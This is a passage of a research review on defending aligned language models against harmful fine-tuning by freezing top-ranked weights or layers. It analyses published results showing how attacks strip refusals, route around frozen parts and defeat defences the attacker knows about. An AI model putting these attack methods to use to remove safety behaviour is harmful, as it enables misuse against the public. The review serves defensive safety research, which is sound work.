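A natural way to show the results is to plot attack success against the fraction of weights frozen, with one curve for the top-ranked mask and another for the random mask at each dose. The two curves must meet at the ordinary attack's success rate when nothing is frozen, and at the aligned model's own rate when everything is frozen. Between those ends, if the top-ranked curve drops at a small fraction while the random curve stays high, the ranking identifies weights that the attack depends on changing. If the two drop together, the freeze is only making training harder. If both stay high until almost everything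 is frozen, either the ranking missed the important weights or the attack can succeed by changing many different sets of weights.

The random mask should freeze the same number of weights in each matrix as the top-ranked mask. Otherwise, a difference between the curves might reflect which matrices the masks cover rather than which weights they select. Training on a harmless task, such as school mathematics, is a useful second comparison, because a mask that slows this training as much as it slows the attack has no special connection to safety.

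If the number of passes over the data stays fixed, a larger dose means both more training steps and more varied examples, so an experiment that varies only the dose cannot show which of the two overcame the freeze. An attacker can also train for longer or raise the learning rate. Researchers should therefore try several training settings for each mask and report the most harmful result, as Hossain and colleagues did for their attacks.

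All this assumes that the researcher controls the training run, as the provider of a fine-tuning service does. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, consider a case between a service and a fully open release. The provider protects a small safety-critical part of the model, for instance by encrypting it, and leaves the other weights trainable. The paper excludes attackers who delete, replace or separately retrain the protected part.

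### The missing direct test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that freezes the weights with the largest alignment updates during an attack. Kim and colleagues reviewed defences that freeze parts of a model in October 2026. They cited a test based on a different score and a method that freezes whole layers, but no study that froze the weights most changed from the base model.

Two published experiments froze top-ranked weights during an attack, but neither ranked them by change from the base model. Wei and colleagues used SNIP, which multiplies each weight by its gradient. Poppi and colleagues multiplied the gradient by how much each weight had changed in an earlier attack, so their mask marks weights that the earlier attack had moved. Neither freezing experiment included a random mask for comparison.

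Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. Wei and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and Meta has released the base version of the Llama 2 model they used. To repeat their experiment using plain weight change, someone would only need to subtract one checkpoint from the other and freeze the weights that changed most.

### Freezing by SNIP score

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, while freezing the weights with the highest SNIP scores on the model's own refusals. They ranked weights within each row of each matrix. They measured attack success with the same 100 requests and list of refusal phrases as in their removal tests. The table gives the attack success rate for each share of weights frozen.

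| Dose | None frozen | 9.61% | 19.22% | 28.83% | 48.05% | 67.27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 examples | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 examples | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The odd percentages correspond to 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of each row in the attention and MLP matrices, which hold 96.1% of the model's weights. Almost all the remaining weights are in the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, and the mask did not freeze them.

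The 9.61% column counts most against the idea that a small set of weights controls refusal. In the removal tests on the same model, the masks that ended refusal with the least loss of ability came from roughly the top 3% to 9% of each row by safety score, after filtering out weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. If the freezing experiment used the same scores, its top 10% contains all of those weights. Setting them to zero makes the model comply with nearly every request, but holding them fixed while training on ten examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 0.53 to 0.52. Training can therefore stop the model from refusing without changing the weights it needs to refuse.

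With 50 or 100 examples, freezing up to 48% of the weights had no visible effect. Freezing 67% lowered the success rate by five or six points, but chance could produce a drop that size on 100 prompts, even without the variation between training runs that Fraser and colleagues measured. Wei and colleagues give one figure per condition and report no repeats for this experiment.

The row for ten examples does show protection. The attack's success rate fell steadily as the mask grew, and the total drop of 30 points is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Wei and colleagues conclude that the freeze is effective only with ten examples and more than half the weights frozen. Without a random mask for comparison, however, it is unclear whether the drop came from freezing the right weights or just from freezing most of the model. A run on ten examples is short, so anything that slows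 training could leave it unfinished.

The freeze must have slowed the attack by restricting which changes were possible, or how much each step achieved, because it still left enough weights to train. With 67% frozen, about 2.2 billion weights could still change. A rank-16 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of this model would have only about 40 million trainable numbers, and attackers routinely succeed with adapters of that size.

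The table gives only limited evidence about deliberate attacks because Alpaca contains no harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The experiment measures how a model loses refusals as a side effect of learning to follow instructions. The success rates are also far above the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found in 2023 with their GPT-4 judge after training the same model on Alpaca. Wei and colleagues say they followed that setup, but the two studies used different test prompts, amounts of data and scorers. Some of the replies counted in the 94% may also be safe ones that contain no apology.

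Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions may also weaken refusal without damaging the parts of the model that produce it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures how strongly each layer favours words of refusal and words of compliance after harmless fine-tuning. The refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and reached a higher level. This evidence is correlational. If the same pattern holds in Llama-2, freezing the weights behind refusal protects something the training was not destroying, while training can still strengthen the weights that promote compliance.

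SNIP and plain change can rank weights very differently, but the largest freeze gives some indirect evidence about plain change. It covered 70% of every row. If the two scores were unrelated, it would have frozen about 70% of the weights that a small plain-change mask selects in those matrices. So the model probably lost its refusals while most of its most-changed weights stayed fixed. This inference is loose because SNIP favours large weights, and alignment training may have changed other ones. Changing the unfrozen 30% of the most-changed weights could also have been enough to remove the refusals.

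### Freezing the weights shared across languages

Poppi and colleagues attacked the aligned Qwen-2 model with 100 harmful examples in English. They then went back to the aligned model, froze the roughly 9% of weights that their five language masks share (the cross-language mask), and ran the same attack again.

To see what the restricted attack had done, they scored the attacked model's weights in the same way, built a new cross-language mask and copied only the newly selected weights into the aligned model. The table gives the violation rates.

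| Qwen-2 model | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Full attack, nothing frozen | 50.8% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Aligned, with the masked weights from the ordinary attack | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Aligned, with the newly masked weights from the restricted attack | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

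In English the two grafts differ by 1.2 points, which would be about four of the 315 prompts in MultiJail, one of the two test sets. The differences in Chinese and Arabic are larger, but the new weights still made the model much less safe in every language.

Poppi and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the restricted attack found another route. The grafting result is the real evidence, because nothing in the method guaranteed that the new weights would produce harmful answers. The other finding, that the old and new masks have no weights in common, would hold whatever the attack did. A frozen weight has an attack update of zero, so its score, the update times the gradient, is also zero, and it cannot rank above any weight with a positive score.

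Even the graft results are less comparable than the table suggests. After the freeze, the masks for the five languages shared 99.9% of their weights, compared with 45.8% before. If each mask still held 20% of the model, as the description of the method implies, the new graft copied about 20% of the weights and the old one only 9%. The restricted attack therefore needed roughly twice as many copied weights to do about the same harm.

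Poppi and colleagues interpret the near-perfect overlap as a sign that few safety-related weights remained after the freeze. That does not follow, because a top-20% mask always holds 20% of the weights, however little safety information they contain. The overlap could instead mean that the gradients in the five languages hardly affected the second ranking. This could happen if the restricted attack left most weights unchanged after rounding, so that many tied at zero and the program broke the ties in the same order each time. The overlap with a mask computed from harmless instructions was only 31.3%, which counts against this explanation if that mask used the same update.

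The study also doesn't report the complete model's violation rate after the restricted attack, so readers can't tell how much protection the freeze provided. The rate was probably at least about 30%, since part of the update was enough to produce that, but it could have been lower because grafting experiments have shown that adding more of an update can sometimes weaken its effect. It might also have been close to the ordinary attack's 50.8%.

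A further control would show whether the freeze caused the attack to take a different route. The ordinary attack also changed weights outside the mask, and copying the masked weights alone reproduced only 31.7 of its 50.8 points. A researcher could copy all the other weights from the ordinary attack into the aligned model. If the violation rate again came to about 30%, the supposedly new route was already part of the ordinary attack, and the freeze just left it in place. If copying those weights had no effect, the route must have developed in response to the freeze.

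### Where the idea of alternative pathways comes from

The alternative pathways hypothesis holds that when some weights are frozen, training reaches the same behaviour by changing others. Wei and colleagues proposed it to explain their table, and credited it to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. That paper instead examined how alignment training stops a model from writing toxic text, and did not run a fine-tuning attack or freeze selected weights.

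Lee, Bai and colleagues searched GPT2-medium, a small language model from OpenAI, for "toxic vectors", columns of weights in the MLP that push the output toward insults and obscenities when active. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke such language fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed during training, but they became less active.

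A frozen weight's effect can still change because it depends on the weight's input. In h = Wx, freezing holds W fixed, but earlier layers still determine x, and later layers still determine what happens to h. In GPT-2, each toxic vector is paired with a key vector, and the dot product of the key vector and the input determines how strongly the toxic vector fires. Suppose the key vector is (2, 1) and the input is (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 + 1 = 3, and the toxic vector fires. If changes in earlier layers shift the input to (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, and the toxic vector barely fires, although neither it nor its key vector has changed.

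Preference training had produced a shift of this kind by making tiny changes to a very large number of weights in earlier layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues call the shift an offset, and conclude that training had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. They confirmed this by multiplying seven key vectors by ten, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above its level before preference training. In the published version of their paper, they report the same kind of bypass in Llama-2-7B.

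Alignment training can suppress the effect of toxic vectors without changing them, so an attack might likewise suppress the effect of the weights behind refusal without changing them. Freezing those weights would then not protect refusal. This is consistent with the result that freezing the top 10% by SNIP made no difference, but it remains an analogy. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the changes from alignment training were so small and widespread because preference training penalizes drift from the starting model. Fine-tuning attacks usually have no such penalty and might make larger changes in fewer places. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing a similar penalty hardly affected how many weights changed.

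The GPT-2 result also gives a reason to doubt a mask based on plain change. Scaling up the seven key vectors, which contain 7,168 weights, undoes the alignment, yet alignment training barely changed them. A plain-change mask would protect them only if their tiny changes ranked among the largest in the model.

Later work suggests that the bypass is spread even more widely. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set only the toxic neurons to the activations they have after preference training. This accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from shifts across the MLP neurons, which the study sorts into four groups. The neurons most clearly linked to a behaviour may therefore account for only a small part of how training changes it.

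Experiments on refusal itself have found something similar in the activity of individual neurons. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used a classifier to identify neurons whose activity separated harmful from harmless requests in aligned models, then tracked them through 600 updates of harmful fine-tuning. Many became less active as compliance with harmful requests rose. A defence called SafeHold, which supervises only the model's output during training, preserved refusal while restoring only part of that activity, so refusal in these models did not require a fixed set of neurons to behave exactly as before. However, as with attention heads, identifying neurons with a classifier does not show that refusal depends on them.

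*NeuronGuard* (2026) uses the same flexibility as a defence. During safety training, it repeatedly suppresses the neurons that contribute most to separating harmful from harmless requests, so that the model has to spread the signal over others. It identifies those neurons again at regular intervals, because a set chosen at the start soon goes out of date. A freezing mask has the same weakness, because its scores describe the aligned model before the attack and other weights may become important as training proceeds. A stricter experiment would recompute the scores during the attack and add newly important weights to the mask, although a mask that kept growing would eventually prevent any training.

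### Why freezing tends to delay an attack

A freeze can slow an attack even if training never finds a new pathway. A simple approximation shows how much. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss at the aligned weights, with one entry per weight. For a small update δ, the loss changes by about g · δ. Suppose the model begins to comply once the loss has fallen by an amount c. The attacker then needs an update with

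g · δ = −c.

Many updates satisfy this equation. The shortest one points directly against the gradient and has length c / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

Now freeze some of the weights, and let ρ be their share of the squared gradient. The attacker can use only the rest of the gradient, which has length ‖g‖√(1 − ρ). The shortest successful update now has length

c / (‖g‖√(1 − ρ)),

so the freeze has made it 1/√(1 − ρ) times as long. For example, take a model with two weights, whose gradients are 3 and 4, and let c be 1. The gradient has length 5, and the shortest update has length 0.2. Freezing the weight with gradient 4 removes 16/25 of the squared gradient, so ρ is 0.64. The attacker has to move the other weight by 1/3, which is 1.67 times as far.

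The number of training steps grows faster than the length. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, each step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared gradient of the free weights, so the attack needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps.

| Share of squared gradient frozen (ρ) | Length of shortest update | Steps at a fixed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
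| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 10 times | 100 times |

An attacker who can raise the learning rate can make up for the extra steps. Adam moves weights by similar amounts whatever the size of their gradients, so with Adam the number of extra steps depends on the frozen share of the summed absolute gradient rather than of the squared gradient. In both cases, the attack remains possible unless the frozen weights account for the entire gradient.

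The share ρ is the frozen weights' share of the squared gradient, which can differ from the fraction of weights frozen. A random mask that covers 67% of the weights holds about 67% of the squared gradient, which makes the shortest update 1.7 times as long. Under this approximation, the most effective mask of a given size selects the weights with the largest attack gradients. If the gradients follow a bell curve, the top 5% of weights hold 28% of the squared gradient, and freezing them lengthens the update by 18%. The top 70% hold about 98.5%, and freezing them makes the update roughly eight times as long. A small mask would be more effective if the gradients were concentrated in fewer weights. A mask based on plain change or SNIP will usually do worse than the best mask of the same size, because neither score uses the attacker's gradient.

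On this account, a freeze should work best when the attack is short and lose its effect as the attacker adds examples or steps. Wei and colleagues' table fits this pattern. Lee and colleagues found a similar result when they froze whole layers: a freeze on Llama-3.1-8B worked against ten harmful examples but had failed by 25. The approximation does not prove that the same mechanism operated in either study, but researchers can use it to make a prediction before an attack begins. They can compute ρ for any mask from the attack data and the aligned model, and choose a random mask with the same ρ as a control. If the top-ranked mask still protects refusal better than that control, slower training cannot be the whole reason.

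The approximation leaves out several things that could matter a great deal:

- **Curvature.** The gradient changes as the weights move. Free weights with little influence at the start may gain more, which makes the attack easier than the formula predicts. It is also possible that refusal depends on the frozen weights in a way that no change elsewhere can undo, and then a longer update would not help.
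- **Behaviour.** The loss measures how probable the attacker's answers are, and a lower loss does not guarantee compliance. A restricted model might learn the style of the answers before it learns to give harmful ones.
- **Side effects.** A longer update may do more damage to the model's general ability, so a freeze could reduce the value of the attacked model without saving its refusals.

The length of the update may also matter less than the formula implies. Some defences penalize distance from the aligned weights, on the theory that staying close keeps the model safe. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested such a constraint under prolonged harmful fine-tuning and found that harmful behaviour returned even though the weights stayed close to their aligned values. The study attributes this to redundancy, meaning that many different weight settings produce nearly the same behaviour. If an attack can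 succeed while moving the weights so little, forcing it to move them two or three times as far is a small obstacle.

The approximation also suggests how to tell a delayed attack from a rerouted one. If the gradient stays roughly constant, a freeze makes the free weights move in the same direction as in an ordinary attack, but 1/(1 − ρ) times as far, so no new pathway is involved. If training takes a different route, the free weights should move in a different direction. A researcher could compare the free weights' updates in the frozen and ordinary attacks, using the difference between two ordinary attacks with different random seeds as a baseline. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Poppi and colleagues report this comparison, so their results show that attacks can succeed despite frozen weights, but not whether the freeze changed the route.

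## Freezing whole layers during an attack

Freezing whole layers is a coarser test than freezing single weights, because one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model holds about 200 million weights, but researchers have run it with better controls. They chose the layers by how the model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless requests, or by where refusal returns after an attack, and not by how much the layers changed from the base model.

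### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* that a short run of middle layers, which they called the safety layers, lets an aligned model tell malicious questions from normal ones. In the conference version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, they locate these layers in two stages. They first compare the vectors that pass between layers when the model reads different questions, which shows roughly where the vectors for malicious and normal questions begin to differ. They then find the edges by scaling the weights of candidate layers and looking for the range that most affects over-rejection, the tendency of aligned models to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

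The resulting bands are narrow. Counting from 0, they cover layers 6–12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6–11 of 18 in gemma-2b-it and 11–15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini.

Their defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes the band and trains every other layer as usual. They report that it preserves much of the model's safety, performs as well as full fine-tuning and needs less computation. However, they tested it only on ordinary instructions and on backdoor data, which teach a model to respond in a set way when a trigger appears in the prompt. Neither kind of data pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, so the tests measured accidental damage, not what a deliberate attacker could do by training the remaining layers.

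*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) provides similar support, also from a backdoor attack. Freezing the five layers where the model's internal representations shift most blocked the backdoor better than freezing other layers did. But in Llama-2-7B-chat, training only these "critical" layers also gave a lower test loss on two harmless datasets than training only the others. These may be the layers where any fine-tuning works best, in which case freezing them would hinder a backdoor even if they had no special connection to safety.

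### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing against fine-tuning on harmful data in six aligned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (which shares its base model with Llama), OLMo 2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. Each attack trained a rank-16 adapter on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, and they ran each attack with three random seeds. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a recognizable refusal phrase and the original model assigned the text a reasonably high probability, a condition that excludes gibberish. Llama Guard separately rated whether each reply was unsafe.

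They first checked whether the attacked models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier, trained on the aligned model's internal activity and applied unchanged to the attacked model, usually still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. After 100 examples, the chance that it correctly ranked a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request was between 0.75 and 0.995, depending on the model, layer and seed. Classifiers trained on three base models did almost as well as those trained on their aligned versions (0.907–0.944 compared with 0.946–0.976). This supports the objection that much of a model's ability to recognize harm comes from pretraining.

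To find where refusal breaks down, Lee and colleagues copied internal activity from the aligned model into the attacked one. The hidden state is the list of numbers that each layer passes on for every token. The procedure, which they call lockstep patching, works as follows:

1. Run the aligned and attacked models side by side on the same harmful request.
2. At one chosen layer, overwrite the attacked model's hidden state with the aligned model's, for every token of the request.
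3. Let the attacked model's remaining layers continue from there and choose the next token.
4. Give that token to both models, overwrite the hidden state again at the same layer, and repeat until the reply is complete.
5. Count refusals over many requests, then do the same at other layers.

In effect, the patched model has the aligned model's layers up to the chosen depth and the attacked model's layers above it. The recovery depth is the shallowest measured layer at which copying the state produces at least half the refusal rate that copying it at the last layer does.

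On Llama-3.1-8B after 100 examples, refusal returned abruptly. Copying the state at layer 12 gave a refusal rate of 0.00–0.05, and copying it at layer 15 gave 0.77–0.91. The recovery depth was 15 with all three seeds. The true transition could be slightly earlier, because the measurements were three layers apart.

Copying in a foreign hidden state might make any model give a generic refusal, so they also copied states from other requests. States from a harmless request produced a refusal rate of at most 0.10. States from a different harmful request recovered about half the refusals in the middle layers and nearly all of them at layer 27. The copied state therefore has to come from a harmful request, and in the middle layers it works best if it comes from the same request the model is answering.

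### The freeze at 100 examples

If restoring the aligned state at layer 15 restores refusal, protecting all layers up to that depth might preserve it. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0–17 of Llama-3.1-8B, because the average recovery depth in a separate set of runs was 17, and trained adapters only on the layers above. They froze each of the other models up to its own measured depth. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network.

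The freeze did not preserve refusal in any of the six models. The table gives the range over three seeds after 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before attack | Refusal with freeze | Unsafe, ordinary attack | Unsafe, freeze | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 |
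| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 |

The adapter did not cause the failure. Training Llama's own weights with the gradients of layers 0–17 masked, as SPPFT would, again reduced refusal to 0.00–0.01. In the control run, which froze layers 14–31, the model learned the harmful examples much less well, with a training loss of 0.39–0.42 against 0.14–0.16 with layers 0–17 frozen, but it lost refusal just as completely. A freeze can therefore make the attacker's data harder to learn without protecting refusal.

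Using full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Lee and colleagues then tested freezing the layer bands that Li and colleagues had published. As a control, they froze an equally wide band higher in the model.

| Model | Frozen band | Refusal before attack | Ordinary attack | Published band frozen | Control band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
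| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.05–0.14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.04–0.15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.00–0.03 |

Only gemma-2b-it shows any sign of protection, and on that model the control did better on one of the three seeds. These results show that freezing a band of layers that helps against ordinary fine-tuning can fail against a deliberate attack. They do not contradict the original tests of SPPFT, which used different data.

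All four bands leave the bottom of the network free, which is likely a weakness. In separate adapter attacks, Lee and colleagues trained only layers 0–3 of their six models. Refusal fell to between 0.00 and 0.32, and Llama Guard rated 50% to 95% of the replies unsafe. Early layers also matter to *Representation Noising* (2024), a defence that removes information about harmful content from a model before an attacker gets it. When layers 0–10 of Llama-2-7b-chat were frozen while the defence was being built, harmfulness after three attacks was 0.72–0.73, compared with 0.08–0.12 when nothing was frozen. Freezing layers 20–31 made almost no difference. That experiment concerns which layers a defence has to change, but it also gives reason to doubt that protecting a middle band is enough.

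### Low doses

Freezing layers does work when the attack uses few enough harmful examples. How few depends on the model, because some models need more examples before an ordinary attack succeeds, so Lee and colleagues used different numbers of examples for different models when comparing them.

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, ordinary attack | Refusal, freeze | Refusal, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
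| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

Freezing layers still protected Llama at ten examples but had failed by 25. OLMo-2-13B is missing from this comparison because an ordinary attack did not succeed on it with either five or ten examples.

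This table is informative because it includes controls, which Wei and colleagues lacked when they froze single weights. On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the choice of layers clearly mattered, since freezing the same number of layers elsewhere preserved far less refusal. On Yi, almost any large freeze blocked the attack, so its high refusal rate is weak evidence about the lower layers in particular. The Qwen result is in between.

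A stricter control would also match the frozen share of the attacker's gradient. Still, at 100 examples, freezing Llama's upper layers hindered learning the harmful data more than freezing its lower layers did. If the same is true at five examples, slower training alone cannot explain the advantage of freezing the lower layers.

### Safer answers without refusals

Even at 100 examples, the freeze reduced the number of replies that Llama Guard rated unsafe in all six models, with a small drop on Llama and a large one on OLMo-2-13B. The matched control produced almost none of this improvement except on Qwen.

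Lee and colleagues looked at 1,800 replies from the frozen models to find out why. Of these, 30% had no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated them safe, compared with 7% after the ordinary attack. The replies in this group were fluent, with a median length of 55 words, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. A typical one restated the request and said it was illegal, which gives the attacker nothing useful.

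The near-zero refusal rates overstate how badly the freeze failed. The overstatement is small on Llama, where about nine in ten replies were still unsafe after the adapter attack, but larger on OLMo-2-13B, where the unsafe rate was as low as 0.23 with one seed. Every model's unsafe rate was still well above its level before the attack. The freeze seems to have preserved some of the models' disapproval of harmful requests while letting the attacker remove their tendency to refuse them.

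### Where the recovery depth moves

Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the models that had some layers frozen during the attack. They varied how many layers they froze in Llama, and the table gives the recovery depth for each setting.

| Frozen layers of Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery depth with three seeds |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
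| 0–23 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

Some of this increase is unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in both models. Copying their output changes nothing, so a successful attack must have a recovery depth above the frozen layers. But layer 18 was free to change, so the depth did not have to rise from 15 all the way to 27 or 28. Freezing layers 0–5 did not change the depth, presumably because the attack could still use the layers it normally uses.

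The move was much smaller in the other models. The recovery depth was two layers above the frozen layers on Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three on OLMo-2-13B, four on Yi and between four and nine on Qwen. On OLMo-2-7B, the ordinary attack had recovery depths of 15, 15 and 18, and the restricted attack had 18 with every seed, so the depth barely changed. The evidence that an attack moves far when its usual site is blocked therefore comes mainly from one model.

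For that model, however, patching can show whether the restricted attack did something new or only made those of the ordinary attack's changes that the freeze allowed. The experiments on single weights could not show this. With the aligned state copied in at layer 15, refusal was still 0.77–0.91 after the ordinary attack's changes to layers 16–31. The restricted attack could change only layers 18–31, yet it reduced refusal to 0.00–0.01. Its changes to the upper layers must have been different from the ordinary attack's, or much larger.

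As Lee and colleagues froze more of the network, the average change per unfrozen matrix rose to 1.57 times its size in the ordinary attack. The total change fell to 0.55 times its original size because fewer matrices could move, so the ordinary attack had changed the weights more than necessary. They did not compare the directions of the changes, so the restricted attack may have pushed the upper layers in the same direction as the ordinary attack, only further.

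A test in the opposite direction confirms that the damage is in the upper layers. Copying the restricted model's state into the aligned Llama at layer 28 reduced refusal from 0.93–0.95 to zero, while copying a state from a model fine-tuned on harmless data reduced it only to 0.78–0.85.

### Training only the last layer

Lee and colleagues also froze everything except the last one or two layers. With one trainable layer and 100 harmful examples, the models behaved very differently.

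| Model | Refusal | Unsafe | Unsafe after ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00–0.03 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.00–0.04 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.06–0.11 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.84–0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.07–0.10 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.92–0.97 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.66–0.73 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.83–0.91 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.90–0.96 | 0.00 | 0.89–0.95 |

Both OLMo models kept most of their refusals. With two trainable layers, the smaller one still refused 33% to 50% of requests and the larger one 71% to 78%. The position of the trainable layers also mattered. When Lee and colleagues left the first two layers of OLMo-2-13B trainable instead, the refusal rate fell to 1–3%. For these two models, freezing nearly all the layers is therefore a working defence against an attack with 100 examples, though a provider who freezes 39 of 40 layers leaves its customers little to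 train. Qwen, a different kind of exception, stopped refusing in recognizable words but gave almost no unsafe answers.

The Llama result is most relevant to the weights that changed most during alignment training. The adapters in these attacks covered only the attention matrices, which hold about 42 million weights in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.5% of the model. The other 99.5%, including every MLP weight, kept their aligned values. A mask covering 5% of the model holds about 400 million weights, so at least 89% of the mask stayed fixed while refusal fell almost to zero, no matter how the weights are ranked. This does not replace the missing test, because the trainable part of the mask could have been the part that mattered, and about half of the replies were not unsafe. But the result makes it hard to believe that freezing most of the top-ranked weights would protect refusal in this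 model.

### Restoring refusal and defending it

Patching a model after an attack shows which part of the damage, once undone, lets it refuse again. Freezing layers during the attack tests whether damage elsewhere could also stop it from refusing.

A simplified example shows how the answers can differ. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a signal from one layer usually passes on to the layers above. Suppose an aligned model has a refusal signal of 3 after layer 15 and refuses whenever the final signal is above 1. An ordinary attack weakens the lower layers so that the signal is only 0.5. Copying the aligned state at layer 15 brings it back to 3, and the model refuses. If layers 0–17 are frozen during the attack, the signal is still 3 at layer 17, but the attacker can train layer 27 to subtract 2.5 from it, leaving 0.5. Copying the aligned state at layer 20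 then doesn't restore refusal, because layer 27 still subtracts 2.5, but copying it at layer 27 or above does.

The defender has to protect the signal all the way to the output because the attacker needs to interrupt it only once. Measurements on the aligned models fit this explanation. Refusal in these models depends on a particular direction in the hidden state, and removing that direction at the final layer alone ended refusal. The last layers to write this signal were above the recovery depth in two models and below it in two others, so the recovery depth did not mark where the model finished producing it.

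The size of an attack's weight changes was no better a guide. When the attack grew from 50 to 100 examples, its weight changes extended deeper into all four models that Lee and colleagues examined, but the average recovery depth stayed the same.

Research on factual knowledge had found the same gap between locating a behaviour and changing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, which locates a fact by restoring a model's internal activity and checking where the correct answer returns. The layer it identified was a poor guide to which layer to edit, though it may still be where the model carries the fact while it answers. An edit to an earlier or later layer could override the information there, and an attacker who trains around frozen layers overrides their information in the same way.

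### Five checks for a localization

Lee and colleagues also tested a method that repairs an attacked model's weights after training, and found that an attacker who knows about the repair can defeat it. From this and the failed freezes, they derive five checks that a localization should pass before anyone builds a defence on it:

1. Tell the attacker about the defence. A freeze that works against an attack designed for an unprotected model may fail once the attacker trains only the free layers.
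2. Report the range of doses over which it works. The freeze on Llama looks excellent at five examples and useless at 100, so a result at one dose can mislead in either direction.
3. Test harmless requests too. One attempt to restore refusal in Qwen by adding the refusal direction back reached a refusal rate of 0.98, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.
4. Compare it with a matched control. For example, shrinking an attack update sometimes restored refusal as well as a projection in the style of Safe LoRA did.
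5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector that Lee and colleagues built for their weight repair flagged only three of the 14 cases in which the repair failed.

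## Freezing and projection when the training data is mostly harmless

Freezing has worked better against accidental harm, where users weaken a model's refusals by training it on a task such as solving mathematics problems or sorting news stories, than against deliberate attacks. Four studies from 2026 report that freezing selected weights keeps a model safer during ordinary training. They rank weights by activity or gradients, so their results are evidence about whether freezing can work, but not about whether change from the base model picks the right weights. Two related methods do use that change, but they let every weight train and restrict the direction of the update.

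### Four ways to choose what to freeze

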